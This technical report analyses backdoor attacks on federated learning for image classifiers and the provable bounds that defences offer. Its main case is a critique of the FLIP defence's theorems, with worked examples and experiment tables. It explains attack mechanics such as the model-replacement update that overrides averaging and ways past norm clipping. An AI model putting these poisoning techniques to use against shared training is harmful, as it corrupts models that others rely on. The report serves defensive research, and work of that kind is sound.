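# Provable bounds on backdoor effects in federated learning for deep neural networks

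## What can a malicious client do, and what would a bound on it say?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with the devices or institutions that hold it. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and sends back the result, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, which includes passwords and private messages.

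To protect privacy, the server cannot see a client's data, so it cannot check that the client trained honestly. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Many defences have failed. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 13 of them and broke them with at most four malicious clients out of 20, sometimes with one. Their own combined defence withstood every attack they tried, but other attacks might still succeed. A certificate gives a stronger guarantee, because it proves that a loss, a parameter or a prediction stays within stated limits for every attack in a stated class. Most of the difficulty lies in which attacks that class includes.

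### One round of federated averaging

The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $s_k$ training examples, runs gradient descent for a few passes over its data and arrives at new parameters $w^k$. Its update is the difference $u_k = w^k - w_t$. The server then computes

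$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{s_k}{S}\,u_k, \qquad S = \sum_k s_k .$$

Suppose the model has a single parameter whose current value is 2.0. Two clients, each with 100 examples, send updates of +0.1 and +0.3, and a third client with 200 examples sends −0.1. Weighted by number of examples, the average update is 0.025 + 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the next global model is 2.05.

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that, in general, averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce an arbitrarily bad one. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was poor if the networks had started from different random parameters, but performed better than either original if they had started from the same ones. FedAvg gives clients a common starting point by restarting them from the shared model each round, but their evidence that averaging works in this setting was experimental.

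### Logits, loss and the backdoor

A classifier ends by computing one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, if a road-sign model outputs logits of 3 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield" on an image of a stop sign, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label, so here the loss is 0.17 if the label is "stop" and 2.17 if it is "speed limit".

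In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored network that classified stop signs with a yellow Post-it note attached as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. They defined the attacker's goal as a model that is accurate enough on clean validation data for its user to accept it, and that outputs the label the attacker wants (the target label) on inputs with the trigger.

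The second part has two common measures. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Backdoor loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on triggered inputs and the target label, so a higher value is better for the defender. Suppose the second of three logits belongs to the target label. If the Post-it leaves the logits at 3, 1 and 0, the backdoor loss is 2.17. If training has moved them to 0, 4 and 0, it is 0.04.

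Gu and colleagues considered a contractor who trains the whole model. A malicious client in federated learning does only a small share of the training, but it has direct access to the parameters.

### What the attacker controls

A weaker attacker can only change a client's data, and the client's software then trains on it as prescribed. A stronger attacker can send the server any update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argued for assuming the stronger attacker, because malware on a phone controls the local data, the training procedure and the weights before they leave the device, and it can change tactics from round to round. It does not control the other clients or how the server combines updates.

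They also compared an attacker who can send any update with one who can only poison training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the goal was to have cars with certain features (green paint, racing stripes) classified as birds. The first attacker did as well with 1% of the clients as the second did with 20%. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, later made data poisoning more effective by choosing rare inputs, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Honest clients seldom hold such inputs, so they seldom correct the error.

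The distinction between training on poisoned data and choosing an update freely matters even more for a proof than for an experiment. An update trained on poisoned data is still the output of a known procedure, so the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the gradients limit its length, while a freely chosen update can be any length. Some threat models fall in between. In *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the attackers train on partly poisoned data and then multiply the resulting update by a scale factor.

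A malicious client also chooses when to attack. In the single-round attacks of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, then declined as honest clients continued training the model. Even a backdoor they considered poor lasted more than 20 rounds. An attacker can instead send smaller poisoned updates repeatedly. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats the repeated attack as more realistic because it needs no privileged access, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between the rounds in which the attacker participates.

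How often an attacker appears depends on how the server samples clients. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained on handwritten digits from 3,383 people with 30 clients per round. With 3.3% of clients compromised, one attacker appears per round on average, compared with one every ten rounds at 0.33%. Their attacks weakened once the compromised share fell below 1%. Wang and colleagues found that when attackers appear rarely, the attack takes longer but still works if training runs long enough.

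To bound the effect of an attack in a single round, we have to track one disturbance through all the honest rounds that follow. If attacks occur in every round, we also have to add up the new disturbances, and it is much harder to keep the total small enough for the bound to be useful.

### Why plain averaging admits no bound

Let $n$ clients take part in a round with equal weights, so that the server adds $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$ to the model. Client 1 is malicious, and the attacker wants the next global model to be $x$. The update to send is

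$$u_1 = n\,(x - w_t) - \sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i .$$

Substituting this into the average cancels everything except $x$. In the earlier example, the single parameter was at 2.0. Now there are ten clients, and the nine honest ones each send +0.1. An attacker who wants to move the parameter to 5 sends 10 × 3 − 0.9 = 29.1. The updates then sum to 30 and average 3, so the new value is 5.

The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates exactly. Sending 30 gives 5.09, which is close enough for most purposes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this attack model replacement and relied on the same approximation. Near convergence the honest updates roughly cancel, so the attacker can ignore them and scale up its own update. They used a scale factor of 100. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round and watch how well the backdoor works. The server may not detect the attack,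 because many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

Weighting the clients differently does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that outputs a linear combination $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the vectors it receives, with fixed non-zero weights. For any vector $U$, one arbitrary participant can force the output to equal $U$ by sending

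$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

The proof assumes that workers send single gradients, whereas FedAvg clients send the result of many steps, but the same algebra applies. It also assumes that the attacker knows what everyone else sent. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers less informed ones. The server could block the attack by setting the malicious client's weight to zero, but it doesn't know which client is malicious.

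No bound can be proved for plain FedAvg when clients can freely choose their updates. For any proposed limit on the distance between the poisoned and clean models, the attacker can pick an $x$ beyond it. The attacker can also use one round to install any backdoored network that the architecture can represent.

### What clipping buys

The simplest repair is to limit the length of each update. Clipping to length $C$ replaces $u$ by

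$$\mathrm{clip}(u) = \frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u\rVert / C)},$$

which leaves short updates alone and shrinks long ones to length exactly $C$. One client then contributes a vector of length at most $C/n$ to the average. In the example, with $C = 0.5$ and ten clients, the attacker's 29.1 shrinks to 0.5 and moves the parameter by 0.05. The model lands on 2.14 instead of 5.

$C/n$ bounds the client's effect relative to a round in which it sends nothing. The difference can reach $2C/n$ relative to a round in which the same client sends an honest update, because the two updates may point in opposite directions. The argument also requires equal, or at least capped, client weights. If clients are weighted by dataset size, one that reports ten million examples can receive most of the weight in the average, even if its update is clipped.

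Clipping can weaken a backdoor attack but does not rule one out. In the digit experiment of Sun and colleagues, the attacker controlled one client in every round and wanted certain people's 7s read as 1s. Most honest updates had length below 2. Clipping at 3, which limits each client's contribution to 0.1, largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but clipping at 5 was not enough. A year later, Wang and colleagues got past norm clipping by combining rare inputs with training that kept the malicious model within the permitted distance. Clipping still limits the size of the attacker's contribution, which a proof requires.

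The push is also only the direct effect within one round. Over a thousand rounds with $C = 3$ and $n = 30$, the direct pushes alone can add up to a length of 100, which for many networks is no restriction. The attacker also has an indirect effect, because once the global model has shifted, the honest clients start the next round from a different model and compute different updates. Clipping the attacker's updates does little to bound how much the honest clients then amplify the shift.

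Other restrictions can serve the same purpose. CRFL limits how much data the attackers alter and clips the global model itself. Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a non-linear function that gives outliers less influence. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a popular rule of this kind. Without some restriction on the updates or on the rule that combines them, the cancellation described above still works.

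### Four things a proof can bound

Papers in this area use "provable" and "certified" for quite different kinds of guarantees. Each guarantee compares two training runs, so the first step in interpreting it is to identify those runs.

| What the proof bounds | What it guarantees | The two runs it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss on clean inputs rises by no more than a stated amount, or backdoor loss stays above a stated level | Training with the attack and without it; or, under the same attack, training with a defence and without it |
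| Parameters | The two final models lie within a stated distance | Poisoned and clean training with the same starting model, client selection and random batches |
| A single prediction | The model gives this test input the same label | Clean training and any poisoned training in the stated class |
| Number of malicious clients | A stated property survives whatever up to $m$ clients do | Training with every client honest and training with any $m$ of them replaced |

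The first row covers theorems that compare defended with undefended training under the same attack. Such a theorem can prove that the defence helps without showing how far the defended model is from a clean one. The loss bounds for the defence FLIP, which hold for a single linear layer, belong in this row.

Loss bounds also tend to apply to averages. If half of the triggered inputs have a backdoor loss of 0.04 and the other half a loss of 10, the attack succeeds half the time, even though the average of about 5 looks very safe. Small changes in loss can also flip predictions. If a two-class model lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.51 to 0.49, its prediction changes while the loss rises by only 0.04. A bound on clean loss alone does not limit what happens on triggered inputs, since a well-made backdoor leaves clean behaviour almost unchanged.

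A guarantee that the prediction is unchanged is closer to what a user cares about. If the test input carries the trigger, the certificate means that the attack on training did not change the model's prediction for that input. The prediction may still be wrong, because the clean model may have been wrong too. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose prediction no attack up to a given strength can change.

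A poisoned deep network can behave very differently from the clean one even when their parameters are almost the same, so a small bound on parameter change does not by itself rule out a backdoor. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) searched for backdoored networks close to trained ones. For a 56-layer image classifier, changing the weight vector by 5.65% of its length gave an attack success rate of 99.92%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.27% to 91.95%. For a small text classifier that separates subjective from objective sentences, a change of 0.47% was enough for 100% success, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. The attacker in these experiments had the full training data and no honest clients to counteract the attack, so the results show that backdoored weights exist close to the clean ones, but not that a federated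 attacker could reach them.

To get from parameters to predictions a proof needs two more numbers. One is the margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. The other is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which caps how far the logits can move per unit of change in the parameters. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, proved that a change of ordinary (Euclidean) length $d$ can alter the predicted class of a correctly classified input only if

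$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,d .$$

The stop sign above had a margin of 2. If $L = 10$, no parameter change shorter than 0.14 can change its label, but if $L = 1000$, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.0014. For a single linear layer, $L$ is the length of the input vector, which is easy to compute. For a deep network, $L$ depends on all the layers together, and Evans and Tanner estimated it from trained networks in their applications. An estimate is enough for studying robustness, but a certificate requires a proven upper bound on $L$.

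Ordinary deep networks have many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network outputs an attacker's labels. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a correspondingly small change to one layer's weights produces the same labels on the unaltered inputs and leaves the other predictions unchanged. One condition is that the layer is at least as wide as the number of data points considered. Large training sets will usually violate this condition, so the theorem is better evidence of how a backdoor can arise than of whether any particular deployed network is vulnerable.

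Two networks can also make identical predictions when their parameters are far apart. In a network with the common ReLU activation (which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero), multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the parameters substantially but leaves every prediction the same.

Saying that an aggregation rule tolerates $m$ malicious clients is incomplete without saying what the rule still guarantees when they are present. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, requires $2m + 2 < n$, so with 20 clients it tolerates up to eight malicious ones. Under that condition, the vector Krum selects points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, provided that the honest gradients are not too noisy. This helps training converge, but a model can converge and still contain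 a backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum against their attack, it made the attack stronger.

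## How is the change in loss bounded when the model is one linear layer?

Clipping and robust aggregation act at the server, but *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense that honest clients carry out. They search the shared model for triggers that already fool it, then train it to ignore them. When the server combines the updates, this extra training works against the attacker's.

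The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023 and proves its guarantee for a model with one linear layer. Its main inequality is correct and takes a few lines to derive. The paper uses this inequality to set a condition on how accurately a client must reconstruct the trigger, but that condition is vacuous. A small change to the argument gives a non-vacuous bound.

### What the honest clients do

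A client starts the round with the current global model, which may already contain a backdoor, and it doesn't know what the trigger looks like. It looks for one by trigger inversion. Starting from clean images of one class, an optimiser searches for a small pattern that makes the model give them another label. The pattern comes with a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and the search minimises

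$$\text{cross-entropy against the other label} \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |m_i| .$$

The cross-entropy term falls as the pattern gets better at making the model misclassify images, and the penalty keeps the mask small. Zhang and colleagues call the size of the final mask the distance from one class to the other. A planted backdoor makes the distance to the target label very short, because changing a few pixels is enough to make the model assign that label to almost any image.

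Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, and searching for a trigger for every pair would be a lot of work for each client. FLIP therefore begins with ten searches, one for a general trigger per target label. During these searches, the client records how much the loss of each source class varies, uses that to estimate which pairs are far apart, and keeps the estimates for later rounds. It then concentrates on the pairs with the largest distances, where Zhang and colleagues expected that training could improve the model most.

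Clients often hold few or no images of some classes. If a client has more than five images of each class in a pair, it builds triggers in both directions. Otherwise it builds a trigger only from the class it has.

The client stamps these triggers onto clean images, keeps the true labels, and trains on the stamped and unstamped images together. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on correctly labeled inputs that have been altered to make the model misclassify them. The server needs no data of its own and doesn't inspect the updates. At prediction time, FLIP also rejects an input if the model's highest softmax probability falls below a threshold $\tau$.

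### Two runs with the same attack

The proof concerns multi-class logistic regression. An input is a row vector $x$, the parameters form a matrix $W$, and the logits are $xW$. Write $p(x)$ for the softmax probabilities and $q$ for the label, as a vector with a 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$x^{\top}\big(p(x) - q\big).$$

The proof covers one round with two clients, one honest and one malicious. The honest client takes one gradient step. Let $\delta$ be the attacker's trigger and $\delta + \varepsilon$ the honest client's reconstruction of it, so that $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. The real algorithm blends the trigger into the image through the mask, but the proof adds it to the image, so a stamped training image is $z_j = x_j + \delta + \varepsilon$.

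Let $W_r$ be the parameters at the start of the round. With step size $\eta$, the honest client's clean images give an update $u_{\text{clean}}$, and its stamped images add

$$u_{\text{stamp}} = \eta \sum_j z_j^{\top}\big(q_j - p(z_j)\big).$$

Write $u_M$ for the malicious update, and $g$ and $g_M$ for the weights that the server gives the two clients. Without the defence the round ends at $W$, and with it at $W'$:

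$$W = W_r + g\,u_{\text{clean}} + g_M u_M, \qquad W' = W_r + g\,(u_{\text{clean}} + u_{\text{stamp}}) + g_M u_M .$$

Subtracting leaves $\Delta W = W' - W = g\,u_{\text{stamp}}$. The malicious update cancels, whatever its length, because the attacker sends the same update in both runs.

The theorem needs no clipping and no limit on the attacker because it compares two runs that both contain the attack. This holds even though an unrestricted client can move the global model to any weights it chooses under plain FedAvg. If the attacker replaces the global model with a backdoored one, $W$ and $W'$ are both close to that backdoored model, and $\Delta W$ is the small gap between them. Neither run produces the model that would have been trained without an attacker.

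The cancellation also holds only for one step in one round. If the honest client takes a second step, it computes its clean gradients at different parameters in the two runs, so the clean parts no longer cancel. In the next round, the attacker also starts from a different global model in each run, so training on the same poisoned data produces a different update. In the shorter workshop version of *FLIP*, Zhang and colleagues call the analysis an oracle view. The formulas contain the true trigger, which no honest client knows.

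In the paper's setting, client weights sum to 1, but its proof gives each of the two clients a weight of 1, which adds their models instead of averaging them. Many experiments, including those in *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), give each of $K$ clients a weight of $1/K$. With two clients, that makes $g = \tfrac12$ and halves $\Delta W$. The formulas below keep $g = 1$ to match the proof.

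### From logit changes to loss changes

Take any input $x$ and let $a = x\,\Delta W$. This vector has one entry per class and records how much the defence changes each logit. Let $y$ be the label against which to measure the loss: the true label for a clean input, and the attacker's target label for a triggered one. If $u = xW$ are the logits without the defence, the loss is $\log \sum_t e^{u_t} - u_y$, and the defence changes it by

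$$\mathcal{L}' - \mathcal{L} \;=\; \log \frac{\sum_t e^{u_t + a_t}}{\sum_t e^{u_t}} - a_y \;=\; \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{a_t} - a_y ,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the undefended model gives to class $t$. The last sum is a weighted average of the numbers $e^{a_t}$, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Taking logarithms gives the paper's Theorem 1:

$$\min_t a_t - a_y \;\le\; \mathcal{L}' - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; \max_t a_t - a_y .$$

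The defender wants the lower bound to be high for triggered inputs. The upper bound matters for clean inputs because it limits how much the defence can harm ordinary predictions.

Nothing in this derivation requires a linear model. The inequality holds for any classifier that ends in a softmax, as long as $a$ stands for the change in its logits. The single linear layer matters because it gives an explicit formula for $a$ in terms of the training data:

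$$a = \eta \sum_j (x \cdot z_j)\,\big(q_j - p(z_j)\big).$$

Training on each stamped image raises the logit of its true class and lowers the others in proportion to the probability the model gave them. The inner product $x \cdot z_j$ scales these changes for the input $x$. If the reconstructed trigger fools the model, $p(z_j)$ is large at the target label and the target logit drops sharply. A pattern that doesn't fool the model hardly changes the target logit, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that stamping random patterns did not change attack success.

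### The condition on trigger error

Theorem 2 sums the lower bound from Theorem 1 over a set of triggered test inputs $x_s + \delta$. It is meant to show that if the client reconstructs the trigger to within a stated error, the backdoor loss will not fall.

For each of these inputs, let $t_s$ be the class with the lowest entry of $a$, and let $d_s$ be the column vector with $+1$ at $t_s$ and $-1$ at the target label $y$. If $t_s$ and $y$ are the same class, the two entries cancel and $d_s = 0$. The summed lower bound is then $\sum_s (x_s + \delta)\,\Delta W\, d_s$. Substituting $x_s + \delta = z_s - \varepsilon$ turns it into

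$$\sum_s z_s\, \Delta W\, d_s \;-\; \varepsilon \cdot v, \qquad v = \sum_s \Delta W\, d_s .$$

Zhang and colleagues treat this expression as linear in $\varepsilon$ and ask how large the entries of $\varepsilon$ can be before the worst choice makes it negative. The answer is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_s z_s\, \Delta W\, d_s}{\sum_k |v_k|} ,$$

and the theorem guarantees that the total backdoor loss does not fall if no entry of $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\alpha$ in size.

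Both $z_s$ and $\Delta W$ contain $\varepsilon$, so the expression is not really linear. The permitted error also depends on the error it is supposed to limit. A client therefore could not compute $\alpha$ first and then check its trigger against that value.

The other difficulty is worse: the lower bound $\min_t a_t - a_y$ is zero or negative for every input. This report derives that result, which does not appear in the paper. The target's entry $a_y$ is one of the entries of $a$, so the smallest entry cannot be larger than $a_y$. A sum of these bounds therefore reaches zero only if every term is zero, which happens when the defence lowers the target logit more than any other logit (or raises it less) on every triggered input.

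Suppose this is so. Then, ties aside, $t_s = y$ for every input, every $d_s$ is zero, and $\alpha$ becomes 0/0.

Suppose instead that some other class has a lower entry on at least one input. The summed lower bound is then strictly negative, so

$$\sum_s z_s\, \Delta W\, d_s \;<\; \varepsilon \cdot v \;\le\; \max_k |\varepsilon_k| \sum_k |v_k| .$$

Dividing by $\sum_k |v_k|$ gives $\alpha < \max_k |\varepsilon_k|$, so the actual error is larger than the permitted one. If $v$ is zero, the formula divides by zero. Apart from ties, the condition is either undefined or false, so it never identifies a sufficiently accurate trigger.

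Part of Theorem 1 still holds if a requirement on the logits replaces the one on $\varepsilon$. The theorem then proves that the backdoor loss will not fall if the target logit has the lowest entry of $a$ on every triggered input. With a single stamped image and a positive inner product, the target meets this condition when the model favours it over every other wrong label, as one would expect if the reconstruction works.

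The half of Theorem 2 about clean data also guarantees little. It restates the upper bound $\max_t a_t - a_y$, summed over clean inputs. This sum depends on the trigger error, again through $z_j$, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a constant that does not. The theorem does not limit the sum's size, and because the sum is never negative, the bound cannot rule out a rise in clean loss.

The workshop version has a different error. It sums the logit changes over all inputs before taking the minimum, which can give a number above the true total change. The conference version takes the minimum for each input separately, which is valid.

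### A sharper bound from convexity

Theorem 1 is loose because its bounds do not depend on the probabilities $p_t$. The exact formula averages $e^{a_t}$ with weights $p_t$, and the theorem replaces this average with the smallest or largest term, even if the model gives that term's class almost no probability.

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so its graph lies on or above each of its tangents. Its slope with respect to the logits is the probability vector minus the label vector. The tangent at the undefended logits gives a lower bound on the change, and the tangent at the defended logits gives an upper bound. With $p'$ for the defended model's probabilities, and still as algebra worked out here,

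$$p \cdot a - a_y \;\le\; \mathcal{L}' - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; p' \cdot a - a_y .$$

Here $p \cdot a$ and $p' \cdot a$ are both probability-weighted averages of the logit changes, so each lies between the smallest and largest change. The new interval therefore always lies inside FLIP's. The lower end of the new interval is positive whenever the target's logit changes by less than the probability-weighted average. However, computing the new bound requires both models' predictions on the triggered input, while FLIP's requires only $a$.

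Consider a model with three classes: the target label, the true label and one other. The honest client has one stamped image $z$, the step size is 0.1, and the inner product between $z$ and the triggered test input is 4. On both inputs the model gives probability 0.8 to the target, 0.1 to the true label and 0.1 to the other class. To keep the example short, suppose that the malicious update leaves these probabilities as they are. The logit changes are

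$$a = 0.1 \times 4 \times \big[(0,1,0) - (0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1)\big] = (-0.32,\ 0.36,\ -0.04).$$

The exact change in backdoor loss is $\log(0.8\,e^{-0.32} + 0.1\,e^{0.36} + 0.1\,e^{-0.04}) + 0.32$, or about 0.122. The loss rises from 0.223 to 0.345.

| Bound | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| FLIP, Theorem 1 | −0.32 + 0.32 = 0 | 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68 |
| Convexity | −0.224 + 0.32 = 0.096 | −0.168 + 0.32 = 0.152 |

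This case favours FLIP because the target has the lowest entry of $a$. Even so, FLIP's bound guarantees only that the defence does no harm, while the convex bound guarantees most of the actual rise in loss.

If we add a second stamped image with the same true label and inner product, on which the model gives 0.1 to the true label and 0.9 to the other class, the logit changes become (−0.32, 0.72, −0.40). The target no longer has the lowest entry. FLIP's lower bound drops to −0.08, so it can't rule out a fall in backdoor loss. The convex lower bound is still 0.096, and the true change is about 0.161.

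The malicious update cancels out of $\Delta W$, but it still affects the probabilities $p$. In the example with a single stamped image, suppose the malicious update in the same round raises the target's probability on the test input from 0.8 to 0.99, with the rest split evenly. The logit changes stay the same, but the backdoor loss now rises by only 0.006. If the update raises the probability to 0.999999, the rise is about a millionth. An attacker who can scale an update freely can therefore make the benefit of one defended step as small as desired without contradicting either bound.

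### From higher loss to a failed attack

In the worked example, the defence works as intended but the attack still succeeds, because the target's probability falls only from 0.8 to about 0.71, well above that of any other class. Zhang and colleagues present their theorems as a guarantee that the attack success rate will decrease, but a higher loss guarantees a decrease only if the loss rises far enough to change the model's answer.

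The confidence filter is supposed to close this gap. Under Corollary 1, a triggered input counts as rejected when its backdoor loss exceeds a level $\mathcal{L}_\tau$ tied to the threshold. For the defended model, the corollary adds Theorem 1's lower bound to the undefended loss. That bound is never positive, so the count of rejected triggered inputs can never be higher with the defence than without it. For clean inputs, the corollary adds the upper bound, which is never negative, so the count can only stay the same or grow. A defender would want the opposite guarantee, with more triggered inputs rejected and fewer clean ones.

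The convex bound can be used to certify that the attack fails on an input. If the target's probability on that input is below $\tau$, the model either predicts something else or predicts the target with too little confidence to pass the filter, and the attack fails in both cases. A backdoor loss above $-\ln \tau$ therefore certifies failure on that input. This threshold is about 1.20 for $\tau = 0.3$ and 0.92 for $\tau = 0.4$. In the worked example, the undefended loss is 0.22, so with $\tau = 0.4$ the defender would have to prove a rise of 0.69, but one step gives a proved rise of 0.096.

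### The linear experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested the proof's setting on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. One honest and one malicious client trained a logistic regression model to convergence before the attack began. When the attacker took part in only one round (a single-shot attack), FLIP cut attack success from 64.48% to 5.28%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 88.43% to 84.58%. When the attacker took part in every round (a continuous attack), attack success fell from 63.78% to 4.90%, and ordinary accuracy from 83.03% to 80.76%.

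These effects are large relative to the two to four points of accuracy lost, but the theorems don't explain them, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with no improvement. The paper reports accuracy and attack success here, not backdoor loss, and gives no value of $\alpha$ or of the trigger error to compare with the condition.

For the single-shot case, an appendix lists 5,816 of 9,020 triggered images as the rejected samples of Corollary 1 without the defence, and 476 with it. These counts match the attack success rates of 64.48% and 5.28%, so they are the images on which the attack succeeded. The "rejected" counts for clean images equal the number that the model classified correctly. The experiment shows that the training recipe can work on a linear model, but it doesn't check the corollary.

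### The deep-network experiments

Most of the paper's experiments used networks that the proof does not cover. The model for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The model for CIFAR-10 was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Data was distributed unevenly among 100 clients, and each round involved ten of them, four of which were malicious. Clients made five passes over their data in continuous attacks and ten in single-shot attacks, instead of taking one gradient step. The attackers waited until the model had converged, and Zhang and colleagues measured the outcome at least 60 rounds after the attack.

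FLIP reduced the success rate of single-shot attacks from 80% or more to 0.13% on MNIST, 3.16% on Fashion-MNIST and 7.83% on CIFAR-10, but most of the nine other defences did about as well, and several did better on CIFAR-10.

They differed under the continuous attack, a severe test in which four of the ten participants in every round are attackers. Zhang and colleagues took this setting from a 2019 study of attackers who split a trigger among themselves. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that the image experiments in that study forced every attacker into every round, whereas most later work samples clients at random. In their own experiments, adding attackers raised attack success in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average.

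The table gives attack success and then accuracy, both in per cent. Median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. FLTrust scores updates against a small clean dataset that the server holds. Each of the last two rows shows FLIP with one part removed.

| Defence against the continuous attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 98.71 | 99.99 / 80.35 | 84.73 / 77.83 |
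| Krum | 0.14 / 97.59 | 20.03 / 73.18 | 18.79 / 40.29 |
| Median | 66.01 / 98.14 | 99.34 / 84.07 | 69.99 / 57.01 |
| FLTrust | 20.60 / 91.96 | 35.36 / 74.63 | 68.70 / 74.85 |
| FLIP | 1.93 / 96.62 | 17.65 / 72.99 | 22.90 / 71.28 |
| FLIP without the confidence threshold | 22.35 / 97.20 | 30.67 / 78.76 | 52.47 / 75.31 |
| Threshold without adversarial training | 51.75 / 96.88 | 98.53 / 79.68 | 83.13 / 72.90 |

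Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences fail in this setting, but in their results Krum beat FLIP on MNIST in both accuracy and attack success, and came close to it on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Krum kept attack success low only by reducing the model's accuracy to 40%. FLIP was the only defence there that kept attack success below 60% without such a large loss of accuracy. Its exact attack success rate is a little uncertain, because the main table gives 22.90% for the continuous CIFAR-10 attack and an appendix gives 17.27%.

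The theorems are about adversarial training, which on its own reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 84.73% to 52.47% in the ablations. The threshold alone had almost no effect, because the backdoored model gave its wrong answers with high confidence. Using both reduced attack success to 22.90%. Training seems to lower the model's confidence in the target label without always changing its prediction, as in the worked example, and the threshold then catches many of the low-confidence cases.

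However, inputs the filter refuses go unclassified, and it refuses some clean inputs too. On MNIST, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered attack success from 1.93% to 0.91%, but also lowered accuracy from 96.62% to 88.86%.

FLIP also remained effective under several variations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their trigger inversion with ABS, an older technique, attack success in the continuous CIFAR-10 test was 22.38%, almost the same as before. On MNIST under single-shot attack, attack success stayed below 1% for triggers up to eight times the original size, and below 2% however unevenly they spread the data.

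Another experiment used an attacker who knows about FLIP, reconstructs triggers the same way honest clients do, and uses them to poison its own data. Attack success was 0.61% on MNIST, 18.94% on Fashion-MNIST and 14.02% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60.08%, so the attacker did considerable damage even though the backdoor mostly failed. The experiment tests only one of many strategies an informed attacker could use.

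Zhang and colleagues describe the deep-network results as consistent with their theory. The results are consistent in that training on reconstructed triggers lowered attack success on all three datasets, even without the filter. But these experiments could not have contradicted Theorem 1, which holds for the logit changes of any two softmax classifiers. In a deep network, the formula that derives those changes from the stamped images could fail, as could the assumption that the malicious update is the same in both runs, but the experiments measured neither. They are evidence that the training recipe helps against the attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, and an attack that defeats the recipe would not contradict the theorem.

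Later tests have found such attacks. *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested FLIP with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and ten clients chosen at random each round. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fixed trigger succeeded 97.88% of the time under plain FedAvg and 4.37% under FLIP, with no loss of accuracy. A3FL, an attack that keeps optimising its trigger during training, succeeded 100% of the time both with FLIP and without any defence. The same happened with a different network and on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues had limited their claims to fixed patch triggers, so the A3FL result falls outside those claims. It may also overstate the attack's strength, because Dao and colleagues found that A3FL's published code lets the poisoned images take impossible pixel values, and that correcting the error weakens the attack significantly.

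A patient attacker can succeed with a fixed trigger. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who controlled 20% of the clients, poisoned only 1.25% of their data, and wanted one class of image misclassified. Without a defence, attack success on CIFAR-10 was above 85% for all ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes tested. The FLIP defence lowered the success rate only slightly.

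## How far can one poisoned round move the final model?

FLIP's bound covers a single round and compares two runs that contain the same attack. CRFL (Xie et al., ICML 2021) compares a poisoned run with a clean one through the end of training. It certifies that the final model gives a test input the same label in both runs, provided the trigger is small enough.

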